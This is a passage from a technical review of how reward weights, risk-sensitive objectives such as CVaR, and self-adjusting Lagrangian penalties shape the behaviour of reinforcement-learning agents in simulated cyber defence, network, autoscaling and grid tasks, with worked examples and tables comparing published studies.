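| Successful attacks on the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |

Agents with the clean-network reward restored 66 machines per episode, while agents with the weighted reward restored 86, even though only the weighted reward penalised restoring. The clean-network agents restored almost exclusively user computers, which stopped the attacker early. The weighted agents concentrated on the enterprise servers. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for restoring, which equals the penalty for leaving a user computer compromised for ten steps.

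Agents don't always use restores sparingly when restores carry no penalty. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, clean-network agents restored a machine on all 100 steps, while weighted agents did so on 81. Restoring at every step was the best available defence, and the clean-network agents' reward didn't penalise it.

### Did the simple rewards lower the risk?

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies if the rewards match the goal and the agent encounters them often enough. The worst cases in Yawning Titan support this, but those in MiniCAGE do not. In MiniCAGE, the worst 5% of cases had 3.11 compromised machines with the clean-network reward and 2.02 with the weighted one, a difference of about 50%. Successful attacks on the operational server were also about nine times as common with the clean-network reward. Agents trained with DQN, a different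 learning algorithm, showed the same pattern in the worst cases, with 2.97 compromised machines against 2.32.

Under the CAGE 2 scoring formula, the clean-network agents had a lower median loss per step than the weighted agents (0.97 against 1.09) but a higher mean loss (1.37 against 0.99). The clean-network agents usually did slightly better, but a minority of very bad cases raised their average. Bates and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They link it to attacks on the operational server and suggest that more tuning might solve it.

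The reward itself may contribute, because it is zero whether the attacker holds one server or all of them. An agent that has let the attacker out of the user section gains nothing by limiting the damage, and earns a reward again only when it has cleared the whole breach. The weighted reward, by contrast, differs between a small breach and a large one at every step.

The safer policy also depends on how much the operator minds the defender's own interruptions. Weighted agents restored the operational server 11.9 times per episode and clean-network agents 0.4 times. Counting only events on that server, the weighted agents made about 11.5 more restores and had 0.25 fewer successful attacks. That trade is worthwhile only if an attack does more than 46 times as much harm as a restore. In the CAGE 2 reward, the ratio is 10. An operator whose factory stops whenever the server restarts might therefore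 prefer the clean-network agents, while one who fears a lasting takeover might not.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the weighted agents learned a poor solution to the CAGE 2 reward. They lost about 99 points per episode by the CAGE 2 formula, most of it through restores, while the best challenge entry lost fewer than 12 under nearly the same rules. One entry that used plain PPO lost about 17. Each restore costs a point and no term is positive, so the best entry can't have averaged more than 12 restores per episode. The weighted agents therefore didn't need 86 restores to score well under the CAGE 2 weights. Bates and colleagues trained with the default settings of a standard software library and did not search for better ones. Their results show that the clean-network reward is easier to learn from under those conditions, but not that a well-trained agent with the weighted reward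 would behave worse.

### When doing nothing wins

Trained agents can fail to act because the expected penalty for acting is too large. If a successful repair is worth 1 and a repair that causes an outage loses 20, the break-even chance of an outage is about 4.8%. A skilled agent that causes an outage in 1% of its repairs should keep making them. An agent early in training that causes one in 20% of its repairs scores better by making none, but then it doesn't become skilled. Knox and colleagues' self-driving car learns to stay parked for the same reason.

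Some reward functions also give points for inaction. Bates and colleagues report that the standard reward in Yawning Titan gives +0.5 for doing nothing, −1 for restoring a machine and −10 for isolating one. It has no penalty for compromised machines until the attacker holds more than 30% of the network, which is more than 15 machines in a network of 50. Until then, restoring a machine scores 1.5 less on that step than doing nothing, so only an agent that looks well ahead has a reason to intervene. Their own weighted reward replaces the bonus for doing nothing with a penalty of 0.1.

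Suppose an agent that controls the switches of a power grid earns a bonus of 0.5 for each step on which it leaves them alone and loses 100 in a blackout. Switching is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a blackout by more than half a percentage point. If a line is overloaded and switching would cut the chance of a blackout from 0.6% to 0.2%, the agent leaves the switches alone. A designer may have added the bonus to prevent needless switching, but it also affects how much blackout risk the agent accepts.

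Eskandarpour and Soleimani saw a milder case in their simulated 5G network. Moving a phone to another cell may briefly disturb its connection, so the reward includes a small weight for avoiding these handovers. They doubled that weight and retrained the agent, leaving the rest of the training setup unchanged. It then made the fewest handovers of any version they tried, but it also left phones in congested cells, so throughput fell while delay, jitter and packet loss rose. Eskandarpour and Soleimani report the direction of these changes but not their size.

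Another of their tests shows that the handover weight isn't the only influence on the number of handovers. They retrained the agent with equal weights for all six measures, which raised the handover weight from a seventh of the throughput weight to the same value, a much larger increase than doubling it. The number of handovers stayed about the same. The weights for packet loss and jitter also rose, and moving phones out of crowded cells reduces both, so these increases may have offset the effect of the higher handover weight.

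### When the penalty is too rare to learn from

The disaster penalty applies only to the event an operator most wants to avoid, but agents trained with it defended worst in both simulators. In MiniCAGE, they allowed 4.93 successful attacks per episode, compared with 0.03 for the weighted agents and 0.28 for the clean-network agents, whose reward has no term for these attacks.

Bates and colleagues explain that this kind of penalty disappears as the agent improves. Under the disaster penalty in Yawning Titan, the agent loses a point only when the attacker holds every machine, so an agent that can prevent this has nothing more to learn from. With decoys available and the attacker moving first, agents trained with this penalty had an average reward of 0.0, the highest possible, even though an average of 9.3 machines were compromised.

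The explanation fits MiniCAGE less well, because nearly five successful attacks per episode should give the agent plenty to learn from. The agent may struggle there because an attack succeeds only after the intruder has gone through several machines, so it has to connect the penalty with choices it made many steps earlier. Consistent with this, the agents with the disaster penalty mostly restored the machine where the penalty arises. They restored the operational server 17 times per episode and user computers fewer than 7 times.

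Successful attacks rose from 0.28 to 2.56 per episode when the disaster penalty was added to the clean-network reward. A perfect learner would never respond to an added penalty by causing more of the penalised event, so the increase must come from how these agents learned or from chance. Designers can't assume that raising a penalty and retraining will make the event rarer.

Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from the clean-network reward, so the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. In a network of ten machines, these agents did about as well as those with the original reward. Negative rewards therefore do not by themselves make agents perform worse. The shifted reward is still informative because it changes at the first breach, long before the attacker controls every machine.

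A shift of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged but can still interfere with training. In a further test with several different shifts, learning was at first highly ineffective. Standard PPO applies a single limit to updates of both the policy and the estimate of future rewards. A constant shift caused large errors in that estimate, which used up the shared limit. Separate limits and some extra tuning fixed the problem.

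Raising the penalty weight makes the correction from each example larger, but it doesn't give the agent more examples to learn from. A training run of 2.5 million steps, the length used for MiniCAGE, contains about 250 examples of an event that occurs once in 10,000 steps, but only two or three of an event that occurs once in a million.

Mern, Hatch and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems*, had to solve this problem for a simulated industrial plant. Its network has 33 computers and servers and 50 controllers that operate the machinery. An attacker spends months moving through the computers before it damages any controllers, and each step of the simulation lasts an hour. The agent can investigate or repair computers, but repairs interrupt the people who use them. Apart from a bonus for reaching the end of the episode, the reward for each step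 is

r = (1 − 0.05 · disrupted − 0.1 · destroyed) + 0.1 · (1 − action costs)

The first part counts damaged controllers, and the second adds up the disruption from the agent's actions. Rebooting a workstation adds 0.01 to the second part and reinstalling a server's software adds 0.05, but the weight of 0.1 reduces these to 0.001 and 0.005. One controller out of action for an hour therefore counts as much as 50 reboots or ten server reinstallations.

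This reward alone gave the agent too little information over episodes of up to 5,000 steps. Mern and colleagues added a training reward based on changes in the number of compromised computers, and report that the agent could not learn a meaningful policy without it. They designed the added reward to be potential-based, a form that Ng and colleagues showed does not change which policy is best, and evaluated the agent only on the original reward.

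Neither the trained agent nor a playbook (a set of fixed responses to alerts) lost a controller in 100 simulated attacks. But the agent's actions caused nearly 30% less disruption, with an average penalty of 0.15 per step against the playbook's 0.21. A third defender intervened frequently, choosing its repairs from estimates of which computers the attacker had compromised. It caused more disruption, at 0.40 per step, and still ended with an average of 5.6 controllers out of action.

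Because the weight on disruption is small, these differences hardly affect the total reward. The agent scored 2,150 and the playbook 2,143, a gap of 0.3%. An operator who compared only the totals would miss most of the agent's improvements. Mern and colleagues kept the weight at 0.1 in every experiment, so their results don't show how the agent would have behaved with a larger one.

### When harm moves to a cheaper category

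An agent can also reduce one penalty by causing more of something that the reward penalises less. Bates and colleagues' tests in Yawning Titan allow a direct comparison, because the weighted reward is the per-machine penalty with charges added for the agent's actions. The charges are 0.5 for restoring a machine and 0.25 for placing a decoy. The table shows how often agents took each action per 100 steps, with and without the charges:

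| Order of moves | Restores, free | Restores, charged | Decoys, free | Decoys, charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | 88 | 81 | 12 | 19 |
| Defender first | 60 | 41 | 40 | 58 |
| Random | 89 | 81 | 11 | 18 |

In all three cases, agents restored fewer machines and placed more decoys when both actions were penalised. The average number of compromised machines hardly changed, from 6.29 without the penalties to 6.21 with them. If decoys disturb users half as much as restores, this is the outcome the designer wanted. But Bates and colleagues describe the decoy penalty as arbitrary. They based it on the idea that wiping a machine disrupts more than briefly disturbing one of its services. If decoys are as disruptive as restores, the agents only moved the disruption to an action that was penalised too little.

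The weighted agents in MiniCAGE may have done something similar with harm from the attacker. They almost eliminated successful attacks, which carry a penalty of 10, but the attacker still gained full control of enterprise servers about 22 times per episode and of the operational server about 8 times. Against the clean-network agents, those figures were 1.3 and 0.3. An operator who monitored only successful attacks would think the defence was nearly perfect.

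Bates and colleagues raise the possibility that sacrificing the enterprise servers is the best way to protect the operational one, because it keeps the attacker busy nearby. They consider this untenable in a real network. The challenge results suggest that the CAGE 2 weights don't require this sacrifice, and that poor training is the more likely cause. Each server under the attacker's control costs a point per step, so an entry that lost fewer than 12 points in total can't have left servers in that state for more than 12 steps on average, even if it never restored anything.

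Harm can also shift to an outcome that the reward gives no weight. When Eskandarpour and Soleimani removed the reward term for fairness between cells, throughput stayed about the same or rose slightly, but the load became much less even. Phones in the busiest cells received worse service, and the reward gave the retrained agent little incentive to correct this as long as total throughput held up.

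### Cloud autoscaling

An autoscaler causes disruption mainly by adding capacity too late. *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments* (Kumar, Verma and Buyya, 2026) describes an agent in a simulation built from 5,000 job records. The agent was rewarded for processor use and lost 2 whenever a response took longer than the agreed limit. If processor use is measured from 0 to 1, this makes a ten-percentage-point increase in use worth up to a five-point increase in the chance of a violation. The complete system used 52% of its processor capacity and violated the limit 11.8% of the time.

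The reward doesn't penalise frequent scaling, but a separate program smooths the agent's decisions by carrying out only 60% of each requested change. Kumar and colleagues report 2,488 scaling events with this program and 3,785 without it. However, their figures for the agent without smoothing are identical to those they give elsewhere for a different learning algorithm, so the comparison is weak evidence of the program's effect. They tested only one pair of weights and don't show how the agent would respond to others.

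Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, ran their autoscaler on two real clusters with recorded traffic from Microsoft's cloud. The agent sets a target for processor use once a minute, and standard software adds or removes replicas to meet it. The reward weights are 0.55 for fast responses, 0.25 for efficient processor use, 0.12 for successful requests and 0.08 for stability (avoiding large changes in the number of replicas). Shaikh and colleagues chose these weights by trial and error, with response time as the main priority.

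They trained two kinds of agent with this reward. The main one has a larger neural network that also learns which of the last eight minutes matter most. The simpler one lacks both features. The table compares them with KEDA, a widely used autoscaler that follows fixed rules:

| Autoscaler | Average replicas | Minutes with average response within 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 11.7 | 98.8% |
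| Simpler agent | 1.3 | 49.6% |
| KEDA | about 47 | 100% |

The simpler agent barely scaled at all and missed the limit about half the time. Both agents had the same reward weights, but the simpler agent earned an average reward of only 0.32, against 0.73 for the main agent. The reward favoured adding capacity, and the simpler agent failed to learn this. An agent can therefore be passive because it learned poorly, as well as because the penalty for acting is too high. An operator can tell which by comparing its total reward with that of a more active policy under the same weights.

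Shaikh and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the weights. They raised and lowered each weight by 50% and recalculated every agent's average reward from the recorded test runs. The agents' ranking stayed the same in all 12 cases, and in all 81 combinations when the researchers varied the four weights together. The main agent's smallest lead over the next best was 0.067.

The recalculation shows that the choice of winner doesn't depend on the exact weights, but it doesn't show how agents trained with other weights would behave, because it rescores the same recorded runs. The main agent ran 11.7 replicas on average, and that figure doesn't change when the recalculation makes the penalty for missing the limit 50% heavier. An agent trained with that penalty might run 15 replicas, or it might learn badly and run two.

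The exact value of a weight can affect the policy even when it hardly affects the score. Varying the stability weight changed the main agent's average reward by only 0.055, the least of the four weights. In the 5G study, the handover weight was only 0.05 out of a total of 1, but doubling it was enough to make the retrained agent leave phones in congested cells.

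## Why a heavy penalty is not the same as risk aversion

Suppose an operator can run a service in two ways. Policy A causes a 100-minute outage on 1% of days and no outage on the others. Policy B causes a one-minute outage every day. Both average one minute of outage a day. If each lost minute carries a penalty of w, both policies have an expected daily reward of −w, so an agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer either, whether w is 1 or a million.

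A heavier weight can even favour the riskier policy. If the probability of A's outage falls to 0.9%, A averages 0.9 minutes a day and its expected reward is 0.1w higher than B's, so the agent chooses A at every positive weight. The heavier the weight, the more money it will spend to keep A. Penalising each outage instead of each minute, as Azure's team did, makes B's expected penalty 100 times A's, because A causes an outage once in a hundred days on average and B causes one every day.

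Economists call such an agent *risk-neutral* because it optimises only the average outcome. A *risk-averse* agent accepts a somewhat worse average to make bad days less severe. An operator whose customers tolerate a one-minute outage but leave after one that lasts all afternoon wants a risk-averse agent, and changing the weight per minute of disruption won't produce one.

### Objectives that depend on the spread

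Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, review 72 papers and give a general form for risk-sensitive objectives: the expected total reward minus β times a measure of risk. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a common measure. If L is the number of minutes lost in a day, the agent minimises

E[L] + β · Var(L)

where E stands for the expected value. The variance is 99 for policy A and zero for policy B.

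*Exponential utility* makes each further minute worse than the last. The agent minimises

(1/θ) · ln E[e^(θL)]

When θ is close to zero, this is almost the plain average. As θ grows, it approaches the worst possible outcome. Policy A is as bad as a guaranteed 54-minute outage when θ = 0.1, but only as bad as a guaranteed 1.7-minute outage when θ = 0.01.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over the worst given share of cases. Bates and colleagues used it to measure their cyber defenders, but an agent can also train on it. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give a formula for rewards, which for losses becomes

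CVaR = the minimum over y of y + E[max(L − y, 0)] / α

where α is the share of cases and the best y is the loss at which the worst cases begin. For policy A, the worst 5% of days contain the 1% with a 100-minute outage and another 4% with none, so they average 20 minutes.

The table adds a policy C, which causes a 20-minute outage on 5% of days and so also averages one minute:

| Objective (lower is better) | A | B | C |
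|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average plus 0.1 × variance | 10.9 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.1 | 54 | 1 | 2.8 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20 | 1 | 20 |

At the 5% level, CVaR separates A from B but not from C, because it averages the worst 5% of outcomes and ignores how losses are spread within them. At the 1% level, it is 100 for A and 20 for C. The operator therefore has to choose the level with a particular size of disaster in mind.

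A variance penalty has a different weakness, which is that it penalises good luck as well as bad. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the two random rewards are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. Once β exceeds 2, the agent gives up a point whenever its first reward is 1, even though this improves no outcome.

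The length of the period matters too. A service runs continuously, so the designer has to decide whether L covers a day or a month. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines CVaR over an operating period that begins once the system has settled into its usual behaviour. On the worst 5% of days, policy A loses 20 times as many minutes as policy B. If outages on different days are independent, A loses about 179 minutes in the worst 5% of 30-day months and B loses 30. The ratio drops to about six because good days offset more of the bad ones over a longer period.

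### What these objectives cost in training

If policy A is simulated for a hundred days, there is a 37% chance that no outage occurs. A then looks perfect on every measure in the table, including the plain average. Risk-sensitive objectives make this problem worse because they depend more on the rare days with an outage.

With a variance penalty, every simulated run still contributes to learning. But the penalty contains the square of an average, so an unbiased update needs two independent batches of runs. With exponential utility and θ = 0.1, a day with a 100-minute outage counts about 22,000 times as much as a day without one. A single run can then dominate an update and make training unstable. A smaller θ avoids this but removes most of the risk aversion.

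Luo and Delage explain that the standard method of CVaR training updates the policy using only the worst share of runs. At the 5% level, the agent learns nothing from 950 out of 1,000 runs, including those in which it avoided a disaster. The update can also vanish if all the worst runs have the same total reward, because it depends on the differences between them. Clipping the outage penalty to a single value could easily cause this. Luo and Delage add a second term to the objective so that the agent learns from every run, and their agents learned faster and reached better results than agents trained with the standard method.

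Rarer disasters leave even fewer observations. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) fit a statistical model of extreme values to the losses above a threshold and train on the CVaR that the model implies. They tested this on financial hedging with rare, violent market movements. The resulting policies behaved much like those trained on ordinary CVaR estimates under normal conditions, but lost less in extreme scenarios. The improvement depends on the model being right about losses larger than any in the data.

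### The running total

A squared penalty also separates the two policies if it applies to the day's total. Policy A then has an average penalty of 0.01 × 100² = 100, and policy B has a penalty of 1. Squaring each minute separately makes no difference, because one squared is one. Su and colleagues apply their quadratic penalty for response times to each interval separately, so the total penalty is the same whether slowdowns fall on one day or are spread over several.

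The designer can spread a squared total over the steps by charging 2n − 1 for the n-th lost minute. The first minute costs 1, the second 3 and the hundredth 199, which add up to 10,000. The agent needs to observe n, because the best action can depend on it. Suppose a restart loses one minute for certain, while waiting brings a 2% chance of a 20-minute outage, and nothing else will go wrong that day:

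| Minutes already lost | Added penalty for restarting | Expected added penalty for waiting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | Restart |
| 5 | 11 | 12 | Restart |
| 6 | 13 | 12.8 | Wait |
| 20 | 41 | 24 | Wait |

Waiting loses only 0.4 minutes on average, so a risk-neutral agent always waits. The agent with the squared penalty restarts when it has lost little time that day, but waits once it has lost six minutes, because the added penalty for losing twenty more minutes is then smaller relative to that for losing one more. If the agent can't see the running total, it can't tell these situations apart and has to treat them alike.

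CVaR generally needs the same information. Luo and Delage describe a method called return capping, which turns the CVaR formula into a reward for each step once y is fixed. With y at ten minutes, the agent loses nothing for the first ten minutes of outage in a day and 1 for every minute after that. But the right y depends on the policy, so the algorithm has to find both.

Exponential utility without discounting is an exception, because each lost minute multiplies the cost of everything that follows by the same factor, e^θ. Past outages therefore scale the costs of all the agent's options equally and don't change which option is best. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) proves that preferences that ignore the past in this way may require a multiplier as well as a reward at each step, so a plain sum of rewards may not express them.

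### What ordinary rewards can express

Most reinforcement learning uses *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a designer could make an agent risk-averse by choosing a different reward of this kind. They prove that if two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable course of events in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the total discounted reward under one must equal the total under the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

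Neither change alters an agent's attitude to risk. No Markovian reward can therefore produce totals equal to the exponential, the logarithm or a quadratic function of the original totals, which are the standard ways to model risk aversion. For example, squaring the number of lost minutes requires a penalty of 1 for the first minute and 3 for the second, but if the state records only that the service is down, a Markovian reward gives both minutes the same penalty.

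Skalse and Abate set out limits to their result. A Markovian reward can make any single fixed policy the best one, for example by giving +1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. But the designer must already know the policy, and the reward doesn't rank the imperfect policies that training usually produces. The theorem also covers sequences of events that could never happen in a given system. In a tree-shaped system, where only one sequence of events can lead to each state, the state identifies the whole past, so a designer can transform the totals in any way. Skalse and Abate object that this takes detailed knowledge of the system and that the reward wouldn't carry over to another system.

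Their results bear on the debate over the *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that maximising the expected sum of a reward can represent any goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that some tasks have no suitable Markovian reward, but left open what rewards that depend on the past could represent.

Bowling and colleagues, writing before Skalse and Abate, offer the most complete defence. They begin with a person's preferences between gambles over whole histories. If these preferences satisfy four classical axioms of rational choice, each history can be assigned a number u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. The reward for each step can then be the change in u over that step, and these rewards add up to u. For the squared penalty, this gives the charge of 2n − 1 for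 the n-th minute.

A fifth axiom is necessary if the reward may depend only on the latest observation. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that risk-sensitive goals can violate this axiom, as in their example of the agent that throws away a point. They reply that adding the missing information to the state solves the problem. This is easy for outages because a counter of lost minutes works for any service, so Skalse and Abate's objection about detailed knowledge has little force here.

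The remedy doesn't fully cover variance and CVaR, which can break one of the first four axioms, independence. Under that axiom, someone who prefers B to A should still prefer B if, on one day in ten, a power cut causes the same 200-minute outage under either policy. But the worst 5% of days are then all power cuts, so CVaR at that level is the same for A and B. An operator may see that as a reason to distrust CVaR rather than the axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally from the debate that writing a goal as a single reward rules out goals whose outcomes can't be compared.

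### When a weight is enough

Suppose that policy 1 is the best for a penalty weight w and policy 2 is the best for a larger weight W. Let g be each policy's average reward from everything else and n its average number of outages. Then

g₁ − w·n₁ ≥ g₂ − w·n₂ and g₂ − W·n₂ ≥ g₁ − W·n₁

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives (W − w) · n₁ ≥ (W − w) · n₂, so policy 2 causes no more outages than policy 1. If the penalty is heavy enough, a perfect learner takes any feasible step that makes outages rarer.

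A heavy penalty is often all an operator needs. If a rare outage happens at most once and always does the same harm, its probability determines the whole distribution of outcomes. Lowering the average harm then also lowers the risk, so a larger weight can substitute for risk aversion. The designer can keep using standard algorithms, which learn from every run.

A designer can extend this to long outages by listing them as a separate event. Suppose the agent loses 1 for each minute of outage and a further 500 when an outage passes 60 minutes. Policy A then has an expected penalty of 6 and policy B of 1. The agent has to observe how long the current outage has lasted, but it needs no special training method. It remains risk-neutral about anything that isn't on the list. Policy C still has a penalty of 1 because its outages last only 20 minutes. A 1% chance of ten long outages in a week also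 counts the same as a 10% chance of one.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its procedure for deciding whether a company can rely on an AI agent. By default, the procedure requires only a minimum average success rate. When the severity or clustering of failures matters, it also allows a limit on a measure such as CVaR.

### A CVaR objective built from penalties

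Some systems described as optimising CVaR actually use weights. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect a software-defined network, in which a central controller tells the switches how to handle traffic. Each switch has an agent that can limit, drop or quarantine suspicious traffic. These actions give the controller more work, so an aggressive defence can overload it and disrupt the network.

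Jamshidi and colleagues state their objective as maximising the CVaR of the total reward, but they explain that CVaR is only a design principle and that the agents train with standard PPO on a weighted sum. A group of language models can propose heavier penalties for signs of trouble, such as a long backlog at the controller or dropped requests. They can also forbid certain actions or change safety thresholds, and an update takes effect only after it passes a series of stress tests. The printed CVaR formula is the one for losses, so an agent that maximised it with rewards would favour policies with the highest rewards in their best outcomes. This does not affect the results, because the training never uses the formula.

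Episodes with a catastrophic overload fell from 11.6% to 2.3%. Like the extra penalty for long outages, a penalty on backlog peaks adds a feared outcome to the events that the reward explicitly penalises. This is a reasonable way to make known kinds of overload rarer, but it doesn't make the agents risk-averse about their total reward. A rare disaster that none of the indicators registers in advance gets no extra weight.

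The size of the improvement is also weak evidence of the weights' effect. Jamshidi and colleagues report that the improvement required no retraining. A new weight changes an agent's behaviour only through further learning, whereas a ban on an action applies from the next decision. The bans and thresholds may therefore account for most of the improvement.

### Experiments that train on CVaR

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) compares the approaches more directly. It uses CAGE Challenge 4, a later version of the cyber defence simulator, in which five defenders cooperate over episodes of 500 steps. One set of defenders trained on the plain reward. Another used the same reward but learned only from the worst tenth of the episodes in each batch. A third had penalties that rose whenever restores and other disruptive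 actions exceeded a budget, and a guard blocked those actions once the budget was spent. An episode counted as catastrophic if its average alert level passed a threshold.

| Defenders | Average total reward | Average of worst 10% | Catastrophic episodes | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | −3,937 | −6,226 | 1.5% | 316 |
| CVaR | −5,131 | −6,509 | 9.0% | 430 |
| Adjusted penalties and guard | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% | 16 |
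| Random actions | −5,149 | −6,737 | 10.7% | 426 |
| No action | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% | 0 |

The CVaR defenders did worse than the plain-reward defenders even on the worst 10% of episodes, the outcome they were trained to improve. Silva's explanation is that they had not yet seen enough varied episodes. The figures support this, because the CVaR defenders scored almost the same as defenders acting at random. The CVaR defenders ran for only 100 episodes, against 200 for the plain-reward defenders, and each result comes from a single training run. The comparison therefore shows that CVaR training can start slowly, but it does not show how well CVaR would do with enough data.

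The adjusted penalties cut restores to 16 per episode, as intended. With them, the agent also had no catastrophic episodes, but this is less impressive because defenders that took no action had none either and earned a higher reward. When Silva added a CVaR term to the adjusted penalties, reward in the worst 10% of episodes fell further, to −11,074. This isn't a fair test of CVaR, because the published formula subtracts the term, which makes the agent learn slightly less from the worst episodes instead of more.

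*Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a penalty weight with CVaR. Its agents run small neighbouring power grids and are penalised for every unit of demand they fail to supply. That penalty alone doesn't distinguish many small shortfalls from one large blackout with the same total, so the method also accounts for the CVaR of the losses. In simulation, it reduced the risk of cutting customers off by 84.5%, but the system also includes a shared memory that helps the agents coordinate, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of CVaR.

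*BCPPO* (2026) tests a penalty for tail risk in a more controlled way. The method trains several estimators of future cost and penalises actions on which they disagree, since disagreement often means the agent has rarely seen the situation. The researchers made two copies of each of five trained agents and gave both copies the same single update, except that only one copy's update included the penalty. In all five pairs, the penalty made the actions with more disagreement less likely. They conclude that the penalty pushes a single update in the intended direction, but this doesn't establish that the final policy has a lower CVaR.

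## Limits and self-adjusting penalties in place of fixed weights

An operator who can't say what an outage costs may still know how much disruption is too much, for example that at most 0.1% of requests may fail or arrive late. A *constrained objective* uses that number directly. The agent maximises one quantity, such as profit, while keeping another, such as the disruption rate, within a stated limit:

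maximise G(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, G is its average gain, D is its average disruption rate and d is the limit.

Most learning algorithms accept only a single reward, so the usual method turns the limit back into a penalty. It combines both quantities in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = G(π) − λ · (D(π) − d)

The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and it acts as a penalty weight on disruption. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, the agent trains on its ordinary reward minus λ times the disruption, exactly as it would with a fixed weight. The difference is that the software keeps changing λ during training:

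λ ← max(0, λ + k · (measured disruption − d))

The step size k sets how fast the penalty λ changes. The penalty rises while disruption is above the limit and falls while disruption is below it. It can't drop below zero, because a negative penalty would reward disruption.

Suppose the limit is one disrupted request per thousand, and each spare server costs $18 a day. The service disrupts 5 requests per thousand with no spare server, 2 with one and 0.5 with two. The penalty is λ dollars a day for each disrupted request per thousand. With λ starting at zero, a step size of 2 and an agent that finds the cheapest policy in every round, training goes like this:

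| Round | λ | Spare servers | Disrupted per thousand | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | +8 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 6 | 13 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 7 | 12 | 1 | 2 | +2 |

At λ = 12, one and two spare servers have the same total cost of $42, and the agent in the table is assumed to keep one. From round 4 on, λ repeats the cycle 12, 14, 13. The agent runs one spare server in a third of the rounds and two in the rest, which averages exactly one disrupted request per thousand and $30 a day in server costs.

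### The weight that matches a limit

No fixed weight reliably produces the same result. Any weight between 6 and 12 makes the agent run one spare server, which breaks the limit. Any weight above 12 makes it run two, which more than meets the limit but costs $36 a day instead of $30. At exactly 12, the $30 mixture ties for best with running one spare server every day, so the reward does not favour the mixture.

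In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show that, under standard conditions, every limit has a matching multiplier, and any policy that is best under the limit is also among the best for the reward with that multiplier. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) lists the usual conditions as bounded costs and the existence of a policy that meets every limit with room to spare. The reverse doesn't hold, because policies that break the limit may score equally well on the reward with that multiplier.

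In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' example, an agent moves between a central area and two posts. It can stay at a post or return to the centre, but from the centre it has to move to a post. It must spend at least a third of its time at each post and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss solves the problem. Fixed weights don't lead the agent to this policy. If both posts are worth less than the centre, the agent spends half its time in the centre and too little at one or both posts. If one post is worth the most, the agent stays there. If all three places are worth the same, every policy earns the same reward.

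An operator can often avoid random mixing by using a slightly heavier weight, which makes the agent a little more cautious than the limit requires. In the server example, this extra caution costs $6 a day. The choice between a limit and a weight therefore depends largely on which number the operator can state with confidence.

The choice between a fixed weight and a self-adjusting penalty also determines what happens when conditions change. If the price of a server doubles to $36, an agent with a fixed weight of 13 goes from two spare servers to one, and disruption rises to twice the limit. With a self-adjusting penalty, λ rises to about 24, disruption stays at the limit on average, and the server bill doubles to $60. An operator bound by a contract may prefer the self-adjusting penalty, while a shop that knows what it loses on each failed order may prefer the fixed weight. *Constrained Federated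 Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026) rejects fixed penalties partly because nothing raises them when violations persist.

The multiplier also lets the operator check whether the limit is too strict or too loose. If the service handles a million requests a day, λ = 12 means that the last requests saved from disruption cost $12 per thousand, or 1.2 cents each. An operator who loses five cents on each disrupted request should set a stricter limit.

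### Targets that no policy can meet

Golla and colleagues tested self-adjusting penalties in the smallest of their task-offloading systems, where the operator's weights are 10 for a late critical task and 2 for a late analytics task. They rebuilt a design by Yamsani and Chenna Reddy that gives each class of task its own target. The penalties started at the operator's weights. After every task, the software took the share of late tasks among the last 200 of that class, compared it with a 5% target and adjusted the penalty.

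Both targets look modest, but no policy can meet them together. The exact model shows that 0.62 times the critical miss rate plus 0.38 times the analytics miss rate is always at least 5.9%. If both rates were 5% or lower, that sum would be at most 5%. The software therefore kept raising both penalties, and the smaller one grew faster in proportion:

| Penalties | Final values (critical, analytics) | Effective ratio | Critical tasks late | SLA cost above optimum |
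|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10, 2 | 3.7 | 2.9% | 11% |
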